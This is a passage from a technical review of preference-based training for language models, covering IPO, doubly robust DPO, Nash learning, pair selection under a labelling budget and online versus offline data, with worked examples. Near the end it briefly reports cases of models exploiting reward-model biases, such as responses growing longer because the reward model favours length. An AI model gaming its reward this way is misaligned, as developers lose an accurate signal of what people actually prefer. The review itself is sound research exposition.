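or π ∝ π_ref · exp(ηPμ) for short. The sum is response i's average-win score, so μ appears explicitly in the answer. The table shows the result for the running example with a uniform reference model and η = 10.

| Response sampling distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 37% | 60% | 3% |
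| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Chen and colleagues use this formula to ask which sampling distributions put responses in the right order. They assume a uniform reference model, so the order depends only on preferences and μ. They prove that no fixed μ always gives the highest probability to a response that beats every other head to head.

A small example shows why. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.5 + ε, while B always beats C. The difference between B's average-win score and A's is then

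μ_C/2 − ε

B overtakes A whenever ε is less than half of C's share. However rarely the collector samples C, this can happen if preferences between A and the others are close enough to a tie.

However, for any particular set of preferences with a head-to-head winner, that winner comes first under some μ. If A is the winner and nearly all the responses drawn are A, A's average-win score is close to 0.5, and every other response scores below 0.5 because it usually loses to A. The sampling can be less extreme in the running example, where A comes first whenever C's share is below 2/9.

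Choosing μ is difficult because the collector has to know something about the winner first. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating preferences from earlier comparisons. They also point out that good models write better responses more often than a uniform sampler, so sampling from one moves μ in the right direction. This won't help if the model rarely writes the better response, as with A and a model that nearly always writes essays.

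Getting the whole order right is harder. For some clearly ordered preferences over three or more responses, the collector can move the best response to any position except last by changing μ. It can't come last because its average-win score is at least 0.5, which is also the average score over all responses. For some other ordered preferences, no μ that includes every response gives the right order.

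These reversals disappear when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and therefore on average, whatever the mix of opponents. Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition, but the running example does not, because A beats C only 60% of the time while B beats C 95% of the time.

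Even when μ doesn't change how IPO ranks the responses, it still affects how strongly IPO favours the top one. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 1 for X, 0 for Y and −4 for Z. With η = 10, if Z makes up 80% of the responses sampled from μ, IPO makes X 1.7 times as likely relative to Y as it was in the reference model. If Z makes up only 10%, the factor is about 8. Both X and Y nearly always beat Z, so comparisons with Z do little to separate them.

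A developer who improves the sampled responses may therefore get a less varied model without changing η. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences under a further condition, which holds when a few good responses are closely matched and easily beat many bad ones. In the example, RLHF and DPO avoid this effect if they have unlimited data and a flexible enough model, because they recover the true Bradley-Terry scores whatever the mix of sampled responses.

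IPO's closed form describes only the optimum. On stored pairs, its loss depends on the same probability ratios as DPO's, so a model trained with IPO on only A–B comparisons can also end up writing C most of the time.

### Correcting for how the pairs were sampled

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) targets the same penalised win rate as IPO but estimates it differently. It assumes that the reference model wrote both responses in each logged pair, so μ is the reference model's output distribution. Developers often have to estimate this distribution.

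One way to estimate a new model's win rate is to have a preference model predict it, which fails if the predictions are wrong. Another is to reweight the old labels by w(y) = π(y)/μ(y), as in importance weighting, which fails if μ is wrong. Xu's team combines them. For a logged pair with label Z (1 if annotators chose y₁, 0 if they chose y₂) and a predicted preference probability g, the estimate is

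predicted win rate + ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] (Z − g)

averaged over the dataset. The added term uses the preference model's errors on the logged pairs to correct its prediction for the new model.

In the earlier example, the log has A, B and C in equal numbers, and a new model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The new model's true win rate against the equal mix is 0.577. The table shows the average estimate under different mistakes. The wrong preference model predicts 50% for every pair, and the wrong μ treats B as twice as common as A or C.

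| Preference model | μ | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 0.577 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.577 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.548 |

The estimate is doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either the preference model or μ is correct. If the preference model is correct, its errors average zero on every pair, so the weights don't matter. If μ is correct, the weighted errors average to the prediction's error for the new model.

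When the reward model and the reference model are both slightly wrong, the bias of DRPO, a method from Xu and colleagues, depends on the product of the two errors. Two errors of 10% would contribute a bias of roughly 1%. Xu and colleagues also derive bounds on how far a trained model falls short of the best one under Bradley-Terry preferences. The bound for PPO-based RLHF includes the reward model's full error, and the bound for DPO includes the reference model's full error. The bound for DRPO includes only the product of the two.

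A simulation with film reviews tested the estimate on a model whose true win rate over its starting model was 68.1%. The estimate became accurate with a moderate amount of data when either of its two ingredients was right. When both were wrong, it hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

Training results were more mixed. On a Reddit summarisation task, a GPT-4o judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those from seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. The 98.5% was against IPO, which has the same target as DRPO with unlimited data, so the large gap probably reflects differences in how well the two methods trained as well as any benefit from the correction. On HH, the version of DRPO that used a Bradley-Terry preference model did about as well as DPO.

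The correction has the same weaknesses as importance weighting when responses are long or missing from the log. Xu and colleagues cap the largest weights, which brings back some bias.

The method also does not change the anchor. With an equal mix of A, B and C and a uniform reference model, a perfect estimate still leads to a model that favours B.

### Making the opponent part of the optimisation

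Nash learning removes the need to choose a fixed anchor. Munos and colleagues define its target as the model that does best against its own worst opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

This is a game between two language models, and at equilibrium neither can do better by changing its responses. With no penalty, both models always answer A in the running example.

When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium mixes several. For example, a population comparing responses X, Y and Z might contain three types of people. Type 1, 30% of the population, always prefers Y to X. Type 2, 35%, always prefers X to Z, and type 3, also 35%, always prefers Z to Y. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. Overall, Y beats X 65% of the time, X beats Z 67.5% of the time, and Z beats Y 67.5% of the time.

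The Nash solution produces X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30%. A model trained by RLHF with equal sampling and no penalty always produces X, which has a slightly higher average-win score than Y or Z. If type 1 grew to 40% of the population and the others shrank to 30% each, the RLHF model would switch to always producing Y, while the Nash solution would shift only to 30% X, 30% Y and 40% Z.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture better reflects the diversity of people's preferences, which is true of this cycle but not of disagreement in general. When one response beats every other head-to-head, the Nash solution always produces that response, however narrow its majority. In the running example, it never produces B, even though 40% of annotators prefer B to A.

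Training works much like RLHF. For each prompt, the model being trained writes one response and an opponent model writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the first response beats the second. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proposes two opponents. In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one, formed by raising each model's response probabilities to a power, multiplying the results, and rescaling them to sum to one. In Nash-EMA, the opponent's weights are a moving average of past models' weights.

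"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, provided the model can represent any response distribution. Because the final model itself converges, developers don't need to store and average earlier models, as many game-solving algorithms require. The proof doesn't cover real neural networks.

Nash learning still depends on the data through the preference model. If annotators never compared A with C, the preference model has to predict the winner from other comparisons, and the opponent may exploit a wrong prediction. Zhang and Ranganath also question whether the competition has to be zero-sum. Replacing the preference probability with its logarithm, for example, gives a game in which one model's gain needn't equal the other's loss.

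### Objectives against optimisation in practice

The theory favours methods that optimise win rate, but they are harder to train. Zhang and Ranganath compared the methods using Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on HH and the OpenAssistant dataset. They trained a judge model on each dataset and used it both to relabel all the pairs and to score the results on 100 test prompts. This let them calculate the win rate each method should reach at its optimum.

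Fine-tuning on preferred responses and DPO with a strong penalty performed about as predicted. RLHF and DPO with a weak penalty did much worse than predicted. Errors in the reward model don't seem to explain RLHF's shortfall, because replacing the reward model with the judge made the results worse.

The researchers then tried 72 versions of win-rate optimisation. They varied the dataset, the penalty weight, the source of the preference estimates, and whether the objective used the preference probability, its logarithm or its logit. No choice was reliably best. In 19 of the 72 cases, the trained model had a win rate below 50% against its starting model, although each objective's optimum should be at least as good as that model.

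Training loss predicted the final win rate better than any of these choices did. Its rank correlation with win rate was significant (p < 0.0001), while the penalty weight (p = 0.13) and the source of the preference estimates (p = 0.97) showed no clear relationship. The comparison is rough, since losses from different objectives aren't on the same scale.

A cleaner test compared two versions of RLHF with the same optimum, so any difference in their results must come from how training went. One version used the reward of the model's response. The other subtracted from it the reward of a response from the starting model, which adds noise to each training step but doesn't change which model is best. On HH with the weakest penalty, the simpler version reached a win rate of 70% and the noisier one 52%. On OpenAssistant with β = 0.1, the noisier version did better, with 73% against 67%.

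The experiments used one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, so larger models or better tuning might come closer to the predictions. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running win-rate optimisation with several random seeds. In theory, they rank RLHF first, DPO second and imitation of preferred responses third, but they reverse that order for ease of optimisation. DPO may remain competitive because it is easier to optimise than RLHF, even though a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better model.

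## Choosing pairs under a labelling budget

Reward modelling and direct training both need labels, and a human label usually costs far more than an extra response. A model can write eight responses to a prompt, which makes 28 pairs, but the developer may be able to afford only one or two judgments. How much the model learns from those judgments depends on which pairs the developer picks.

### Comparisons as a network

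If no chain of annotator comparisons connects two groups of responses, the labels can't show which group is better, because adding a constant to every score in one group would not change how well the scores fit the labels.

Having very few comparisons between two groups of responses is nearly as bad as having none. Suppose annotators make 900 judgments on ten responses of similar quality, split into two groups of five. Only 16 of the judgments compare responses across the groups, and all 16 are on the same pair. The estimated score gap for that pair has a standard error of 0.5, and an error of that size would make a tie look like a 62% preference. The other 884 judgments don't reduce this error because they only compare responses within a group.

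The table shows three better ways to spend the 900 labels, with the standard errors of the estimated score gaps.

| Pairs compared | Labels per pair | Best-measured gap | Worst-measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One baseline against each of the others | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| A chain: first with second, second with third, and so on | 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The chain does badly because comparing its two ends means adding up nine estimated gaps, each with its own error.

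Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a general result for Bradley-Terry and similar models, when the collector fixes the pairs in advance. With d responses and n labels, the total squared error in the scores is at most proportional to

d / (λ₂n)

where λ₂ measures how well connected the network is. (It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix built from each pair's share of the comparisons.) A disconnected network has a λ₂ of zero. For the ten responses, λ₂ is 0.22 with all pairs, 0.11 with a baseline and 0.011 with a chain. The bound is pessimistic about the chain, whose total squared error is 3.7 times that of the all-pairs design, not 20 times. Shah's team also proves that no choice of pairs can bring the worst-case error below a constant times d²/n. Comparing all pairs equally often comes within a constant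 factor of that limit.

Testing on held-out labels may not reveal a badly connected design. Shah and colleagues show that the error in predicting further comparisons of the same kind is proportional to d/n, whatever the shape of the network. A developer who trained on the chain and tested on neighbouring responses would see good results, even though the scores at the two ends were unreliable.

In preference data for language models, each prompt has its own network of compared responses, often with a single link. Labels on one prompt can still inform another because the reward model uses the same features for both. Pukdee and colleagues therefore define connectivity in terms of the reward models that a neural network could learn. For any two candidate reward models, they divide the disagreement about score gaps in the labelled pairs by the disagreement about the responses the developer cares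 about. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates.

Suppose the two responses in every labelled pair have the same length. The labels then can't distinguish a reward model that rewards length from one that penalises it. If responses vary in length when the developer uses the reward model, connectivity is zero. Making the network more flexible never raises connectivity, because it adds candidate reward models that the labels might fail to distinguish.

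Pukdee's team proved that the bound on the squared error of the score gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity. In a simulation with 16 items, they varied how often the rejected response came from the top or the bottom of the true ranking. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they drew rejected responses evenly, 0.2 when they strongly favoured bad ones and 0.09 when they strongly favoured good ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it wasn't always good when connectivity was high.

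### What one label is worth

If annotators prefer one response to another with probability p, a label carries information

p(1 − p)

about the gap between their scores. With n labels on that pair alone, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

| True score gap | Better response wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
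| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 240 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,420 |

When annotators almost always agree on a pair, one more vote for the favourite barely changes the estimate, which suggests spending labels on close pairs. But Pukdee and colleagues find that preferences are easier to learn when margins (the gaps between true scores) are large. In one simulation, they widened the smallest gaps by spacing the scores evenly while keeping the items in the same order. This raised accuracy substantially when labels were scarce, and the benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

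These findings differ because information per label determines how precisely the developer can estimate a gap, while the margin determines how precise the estimate needs to be. An error of 0.3 can reverse the order of two responses that are 0.1 apart, but not of two that are 2 apart. The accuracy theorem also concerns the margins of the test pairs, not of the pairs that annotators label, so it is not a reason to spend the budget on easy pairs.

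Shared features are a separate reason to avoid near-ties. Suppose a reward model has one feature, the number of correct facts, and each fact is worth one point. A pair with a gap of g then carries information g²p(1 − p) about the value of a fact, where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is 0.0025 for a gap of 0.1, 0.42 for a gap of 2 and 0.28 for a gap of 4. The best gap is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. This may partly explain why Sun's team got poor reward models from middle-ranked pairs, since responses with similar scores often have similar features.

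When overall quality depends on several features, the most useful pairs differ a lot in those features but are nearly tied in overall quality. An example is a long, thorough answer with one mistake paired with a short, correct one. Annotators' votes on such a pair show how they weigh thoroughness against accuracy.

### Margin and connectivity in four datasets

Pukdee's team also measured both quantities in real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a linear reward model on fixed text representations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested every reward model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a stronger reward model had relabelled. PKU-SafeRLHF, like HH, emphasises safety, and SHP is the dataset of Reddit replies.

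| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to higher accuracy than the two safety datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. The researchers attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to UltraFeedback's larger margin. But the UltraFeedback reward model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, which alone could explain the lead.

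The connectivity estimates also look unreliable. Connectivity, as the researchers define it, is 1 when the training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's estimate is below 0.001. The calculation depends on the single worst direction among thousands of dimensions, and 10,000 pairs may be too few to measure it well. The estimates might still rank datasets usefully, but four datasets are too few to show this.

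### Choosing pairs for the final model

Accurate scores are only a means to a better language model. Han and colleagues therefore choose pairs according to how much the labels should improve a model trained with DPO. The developer generates many responses per prompt, calculates a sampling probability for every pair, and draws n pairs to send to annotators. The probabilities minimise

tr(I Σ⁻¹)

Both matrices have a row and a column for each adjustable parameter of the language model. Σ describes how much information the chosen pairs can provide about the parameters. For each pair, the developer calculates how much DPO's predicted score gap would change if each parameter changed slightly, and Σ averages the products of these sensitivities over the pairs. The labels leave the parameters uncertain in directions where Σ is small. I, the Fisher information matrix, describes how much changing the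 parameters would alter the model's response probabilities. The trace (tr) adds up the remaining uncertainty, giving more weight to the parameters that affect the model's responses.

For a single prompt where each response has its own score, the criterion simplifies, apart from a constant, to

Σᵢ<ⱼ πᵢπⱼvᵢⱼ

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model writes response i, and vᵢⱼ is the variance of the estimated score gap between i and j. The gaps between responses that the model often writes matter most.

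Suppose the model writes X 49% of the time, Y 49% and Z 2%. The table compares three designs, ignoring differences in how much information each label provides.

| Design | X–Y | X–Z | Y–Z | Labels needed for equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1,370 |
| Two draws from the model | 92% | 4% | 4% | 1,370 |
| Lowest trace | 74% | 13% | 13% | 1,000 |

Comparing all pairs equally uses too many labels on Z, while drawing from the model uses too few. The two methods always perform equally well in this simplified calculation. In Han's simulations, however, drawing pairs in proportion to the starting model's probabilities did much worse than drawing them evenly. The formula assumes many labels, but rare responses may hardly appear in a small dataset.

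Han's team proves that the trace controls the trained model's shortfall, which is how far its penalised reward falls below the best possible. Near the optimum, the shortfall grows with the square of the parameter error, weighted by I. The variance of that error is roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹/n. Combining the two gives an upper bound for DPO of

(C/n) × tr(I Σ⁻¹)

which holds with high probability once n is large enough. A lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant, averaged over a range of possible optimal models. It applies to any method of learning from the labels, so a cleverer training method could improve only the constant.

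The constants could be far apart. Σ leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so the criterion treats a label on a pair with a gap of 4 the same as a label on a tie, although the first carries about one-fourteenth as much information. The proofs absorb this difference into the constants by assuming that scores are bounded. The assumption is convenient before labelling, when the developer doesn't know the gaps, but the criterion may still select pairs with obvious winners.

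The best design also depends on the optimal model, which the developer is still trying to find. Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. They prove that the resulting trace is at most a constant times the lowest possible trace, and that the constant depends on the distance between the two models. The KL penalty tends to keep this distance small. In their simulations, designs based on the starting model did almost as well as designs based on the optimal model.

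They then tried the method on film reviews from IMDb, with GPT-2 Large as the language model and a sentiment classifier to score its output. In one experiment, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the pairs, while the baseline took the first 175. In another, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 pairs for each prompt, while the baseline compared the first two responses. They ran the first experiment 30 times and the second 80 times, generating new responses and retraining the models each time. In both, models trained on the selected pairs wrote more positive reviews than the baseline models at the same distance from the starting model.

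The HH experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 existing pairs, from which the team selected 80,400 or 96,480. The baseline again took the first pairs in the dataset. GPT-4.1 compared each trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the preferred responses in HH, at three temperatures. The selected pairs gave a higher win rate than the baseline at every temperature for both budgets.

This is weaker evidence for the proposed way of collecting data, because annotators had already labelled every pair in HH and the selection covered half the pool or more. The experiment tests which existing labels to train on, not whether generating extra responses improves the results from a given number of new labels. Neither text experiment includes a strong baseline. Comparison with a simple rule, such as choosing the pair with the most different text representations, would show how much of the gain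 comes from the trace criterion.

### Using earlier labels to choose the next pair

Han's method fixes the design before labelling starts, which suits a developer who sends one large batch to a vendor. When labels arrive gradually, an adaptive method can use the early labels to select the next pairs.

The usual approach is to choose pairs that the reward model is uncertain about. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate this uncertainty from the curvature of the loss in the reward model's last layer. Where the loss is flat, many parameter values fit the labels about equally well. Their method draws one plausible set of scores and picks the response with the highest score. It then pairs that response with another strong response, the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain, or a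 compromise between the two.

Tests of the method used Pythia-70M, with another reward model in place of annotators. After 1,400 labels, the best version reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, it reached 63.5%, compared with 54.9%. The 3,500-label result comes from a single run, and the random baseline did worse than it had with 1,400, so part of the larger gap is probably noise. The best balance between strong and uncertain rivals also changed between the two budgets, and a developer wouldn't know it in advance.

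An adaptive method can choose the annotator as well as the pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares choosing both with choosing only one. On the AlpacaEval length subset of the RewardBench benchmark, choosing both gave 80.7% accuracy in one set of results, compared with 77.7% for choosing only the annotator, 75.5% for choosing only the conversation, and 67.9% for random choice. Gains on code were smaller, with accuracies of 56–63% for choosing both and 53–58% for random choice. APO, another active method in the comparison, did worse than random choice on all three AlpacaEval subsets, so adaptive selection doesn't always help.

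Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the model generates responses instead of picking pairs from a pool. For some pairs, one response comes from a version of the current model pushed further away from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. The remaining pairs are two ordinary draws from the current model. In the theoretical version, multiplying out the probabilities shows that responses i and j meet with a frequency proportional to

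πᵢπⱼ / [q(1 − q)]

where q is the current model's prediction of the probability that annotators prefer i to j. Relative to ordinary sampling, a pair with a predicted gap of 2 appears 2.4 times as often as a predicted tie, and a pair with a predicted gap of 4 appears 14 times as often.

PILAF gives extra labels to pairs that each carry little information. When the model's predicted gap is slightly wrong, DPO's loss pushes it towards the correct value with a strength of about q(1 − q) times the error. DPO therefore hardly corrects errors on pairs where the model's prediction is nearly certain. Sampling those pairs more often cancels the factor q(1 − q). Feng's team proves that, under Bradley-Terry preferences and with suitable weights on the prompts, each training step then points approximately in the direction that most increases the true penalised reward.

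Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a simplified version of the method and report that it reduced labelling and computation by more than 40% when they collected data in rounds. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree or have preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

A developer can also choose prompts before generating any responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, propose a method called DOTA that groups similar prompts and tries a few from each group. It scores a labelled pair by

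log π(y⁻) − log π(y⁺)

which is high when the model is more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. DOTA then returns to groups with high average scores, while still sampling the groups it has seldom tried. The researchers criticise methods that keep pairs with a large gap in reward, because the model may already have learned those preferences. DOTA matched training on all the prompts with about a third of the computation. A reward model supplied the labels, so this is a saving in computing costs, not in human judgments.

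### How selection changes the target

Choosing which pairs to label does no harm in the long run if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can represent their scores, and the comparisons keep every response connected. This holds even when earlier labels determine the next pair, because each new label still reflects the true preference probability for its pair.

Raw win shares don't have the same protection. Suppose a response is as good as its opponent, and the collector compares them once. If the response loses, the collector drops it, and if it wins, the collector compares them once more. Its win share is 0% with probability 1/2, 50% with probability 1/4, and 100% with probability 1/4, so it averages 37.5% instead of 50%. The bias fades if the collector keeps comparing every pair.

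When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the choice of pairs changes how the reward model trades off errors across them. In the running example, suppose an adaptive method learns the three preference probabilities and then allocates labels to each pair in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is that pair's preference probability.

| | Equal shares | Shares by information |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 33% | 45% |
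| A–C | 33% | 45% |
| B–C | 33% | 9% |
| A's fitted score minus B's | −0.22 | +0.15 |

The method spends few labels on B and C because their order is already clear. That changes the winner from B to A.

Reweighting can undo this if the developer recorded the probability of selecting each pair. To recover the equal mix, each A–B or A–C label gets a weight of 0.73 and each B–C label a weight of 3.7. These unequal weights make 1,000 labels worth about 580 evenly spread ones. A developer who plans to reweight should include this loss when working out whether selection saves money.

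For an adaptive method, the record has to include each selected pair's probability at the moment of selection, since the probabilities change as labels arrive. Many methods always pick the highest-scoring pair, which gives every other pair a probability of zero and rules out reweighting. Designs that minimise the trace can have the same problem, because the design with the lowest trace may put no weight on some pairs.

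Discarding labels after seeing them can do more damage. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the model also favours A. If the developer keeps every label that contradicts the model but only half of those that agree with it, B wins 57% of the remaining comparisons. Even a correct Bradley-Terry model trained on them would rank B above A. Mistaken labels are also more likely to be kept, because they often contradict the model. DOTA also gives high scores to labels that contradict the model, but it uses the scores to choose groups of prompts and keeps the labels it has collected, so it mainly changes the mix of prompts.

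Choosing annotators also changes the preference probabilities. In the earlier example of two groups of equal size, a method that selects consistent annotators may draw more heavily on group 1, which strongly prefers A to B. If group 1 then supplies 70% of the labels, A's share of wins rises from 55% to 69%.

A practical safeguard is to set aside part of the budget, perhaps 10%, for pairs and annotators drawn at random from the intended mix. Every pair in that mix then has some chance of being selected, and no label needs a weight above 10. The developer can also use the random labels as a fair test set to check whether the selected labels produced a better model than the same number of random ones.

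## Collecting new comparisons from the model in training

Labels collected before training, even on carefully chosen pairs, cover only responses that some model had already written. Training then changes what the model writes. Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a good one 9%, a mediocre one 45% and a poor one 45%. If a developer labels 1,000 comparisons between different responses from this model, about 3 will be between the excellent answer and the good one. After successful training, the model might write the four answers 50%, 45%, 4% and 1% of the time. The excellent and good answers would then be the pair in 82% of comparisons between different responses, but the developer would have only about 3 labels for that pair.

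### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the sampled responses represent the responses the trained model might write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the largest value of π(y | x)/μ(y | x). This value is 50 in the example, because the probability of the excellent answer rose from 1% to 50%. Global coverage means that the ratio stays below some constant for every model that training could produce. Partial coverage requires this only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

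Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while partial coverage is enough for RLHF. In their counterexample, there are three possible responses, and the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose DPO's learned scores for those two are both too low by 0.1. The error cancels when annotators compare them, so it can't be detected from the labels. But it multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1/β), and the lost probability goes to the third response, which nobody has judged. That response gets about 10% with β = 1 and 63% with β = 0.1.

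RLHF avoids this because it calculates the KL penalty on responses that the model writes during training. The penalty is therefore unlimited if the model writes something that the reference model never writes. The guarantee can still be weak in practice, since a model with a modest average divergence can write a few responses far more often than the reference model does.

Fresh responses can therefore help even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which applies DPO's loss to stored pairs but estimates the KL penalty from responses newly sampled from the model. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. It also ended closer to the reference model, with a divergence of 49 compared with DPO's 69.

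Unlabelled responses can't show which new answers people like. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, point out that DPO has no direct signal to promote an excellent response that is missing from the pairs. The model may still learn about that response from compared responses that share some of its features. In an example adapted from Song's, a middle response has features halfway between those of the best and the worst, and the model is equally likely to write any of the three before training. Annotators compare only the middle and worst responses, and prefer the middle one 73% of the time. DPO with β = 1 then produces a model that writes the best response 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the worst 9%. Shared features can also make the best response rarer, as happened in the earlier AuxDPO example after training on the same kind of pair.

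### Better coverage in each round

Online training repeatedly draws pairs of responses from the current model, gets them labeled, and trains on them. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this can require far fewer labels. If the first batch is large enough, training moves the model closer to the best one. The improved model writes good responses more often, so the next batch gives more information about how good responses differ, and the next update is more accurate.

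Let C be a coverage measure related to the ratio above, R a limit on how far the starting model is from the best one, and ε the error the developer will accept. Up to constant factors, training on fixed pairs from the starting model takes about C/ε² labels in the worst case. Training on fresh pairs takes about the larger of C log(R/ε) and R²/ε². With C = 1,000, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels for fixed pairs and about 3,400 for fresh ones.

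Both approaches need roughly C labels before the model learns much, so online training does little to help a model that almost never writes a good answer. The proof also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model can represent the optimum, so the choice of pairs affects only how fast the model reaches it.

### Old responses against fresh ones

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of refreshing the responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how many training updates passed before they switched to the latest version of the model to generate them. For chat, they used 1,000 WildChat prompts and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The table gives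 the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after chat training and accuracy on Math500 after mathematics training.

| Responses refreshed | AlpacaEval 2 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 updates | Unstable | 58.9% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every update | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Refreshing helped a lot on both tasks, but refreshing at every update was hardly better than refreshing every 10. Refreshing less often can make training faster, because computers can generate a large batch of responses in parallel while training continues. The result matters less for human labelling, since few developers could collect new judgments even every 10 updates.

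Training online only on chat improved the model's chat performance but lowered its Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its responses also tended to get longer during training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring longer responses higher. They used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of the model to keep.

Kim and colleagues found a smaller advantage for fresh pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts. Three passes over fixed pairs raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three rounds of fresh pairs raised it to 45.4%. Each fresh round adds new labels as well as new responses, so some of the advantage may come from having more labels. A fairer test for a developer with a fixed budget would give both methods the same number of labels.

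### When other models' responses work better

A separate choice is whether the responses come from the model in training or from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources on UltraFeedback prompts, with one preference model labelling all the pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores after one round.

| Model | Before training | Own responses | Other models' responses |
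|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 34.0% | 27.7% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 13.7% | 20.8% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

Llama 3 improved more when trained on its own responses, Zephyr improved more when trained on other models' responses, and Phi-2 barely changed with either. After Zephyr had trained on other models' responses, however, a second round on its own responses raised its score to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% after a second round on other models' responses.

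Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses and later benefits more from high-quality ones. Kim's theory similarly suggests that a weak model's own responses may contain too few good answers to learn from, and that borrowed responses can improve the model enough for it to learn from its own.

The best source of responses also depends on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on equal numbers of pairs and changed only where the responses came from. The model scored 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2 before training, 27.3% after training on its own responses, 27.9% after training on other models' responses, and 29.4% after training on an equal mix of the two. Compared with training on other models' responses, training on its own gave scores 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3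 lower on recommendations. All of the model's own responses came from the starting model, so the small overall difference between the two sources doesn't contradict Lanchantin's finding about refreshing them.

In at least one case, collecting new comparisons during training didn't help. *CroCo* (2026) reports that offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points on Danish tasks, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper suggests that online training let the model exploit the reward model's biases. This is plausible, because a model that keeps generating new responses has more chances to find ones the reward model overrates. But the difference is small and comes from one model.

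Refreshing only the rejected responses also has limited value. Pan and colleagues show that if the preferred responses stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones, DPO essentially becomes imitation of the preferred responses. If each pair has about the same weight, DPO's downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel out on average, leaving only the push towards the preferred ones. They cancel because DPO pushes down each response in proportion to how often the model writes it, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

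### A loop between the model and its data

Chen and colleagues study what happens over many rounds when each model helps to produce the data for the next. Each round has three steps:

1. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current model πₜ and the rest from a fixed source π₀, so μₜ = λπₜ + (1 − λ)π₀.
2. The reference model follows the current model to a degree α. It is proportional to πₜ^α · π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference model and α = 1 replaces it with the current model.
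3. IPO trains the next model with update strength η, multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(η × its average-win score) and rescaling.

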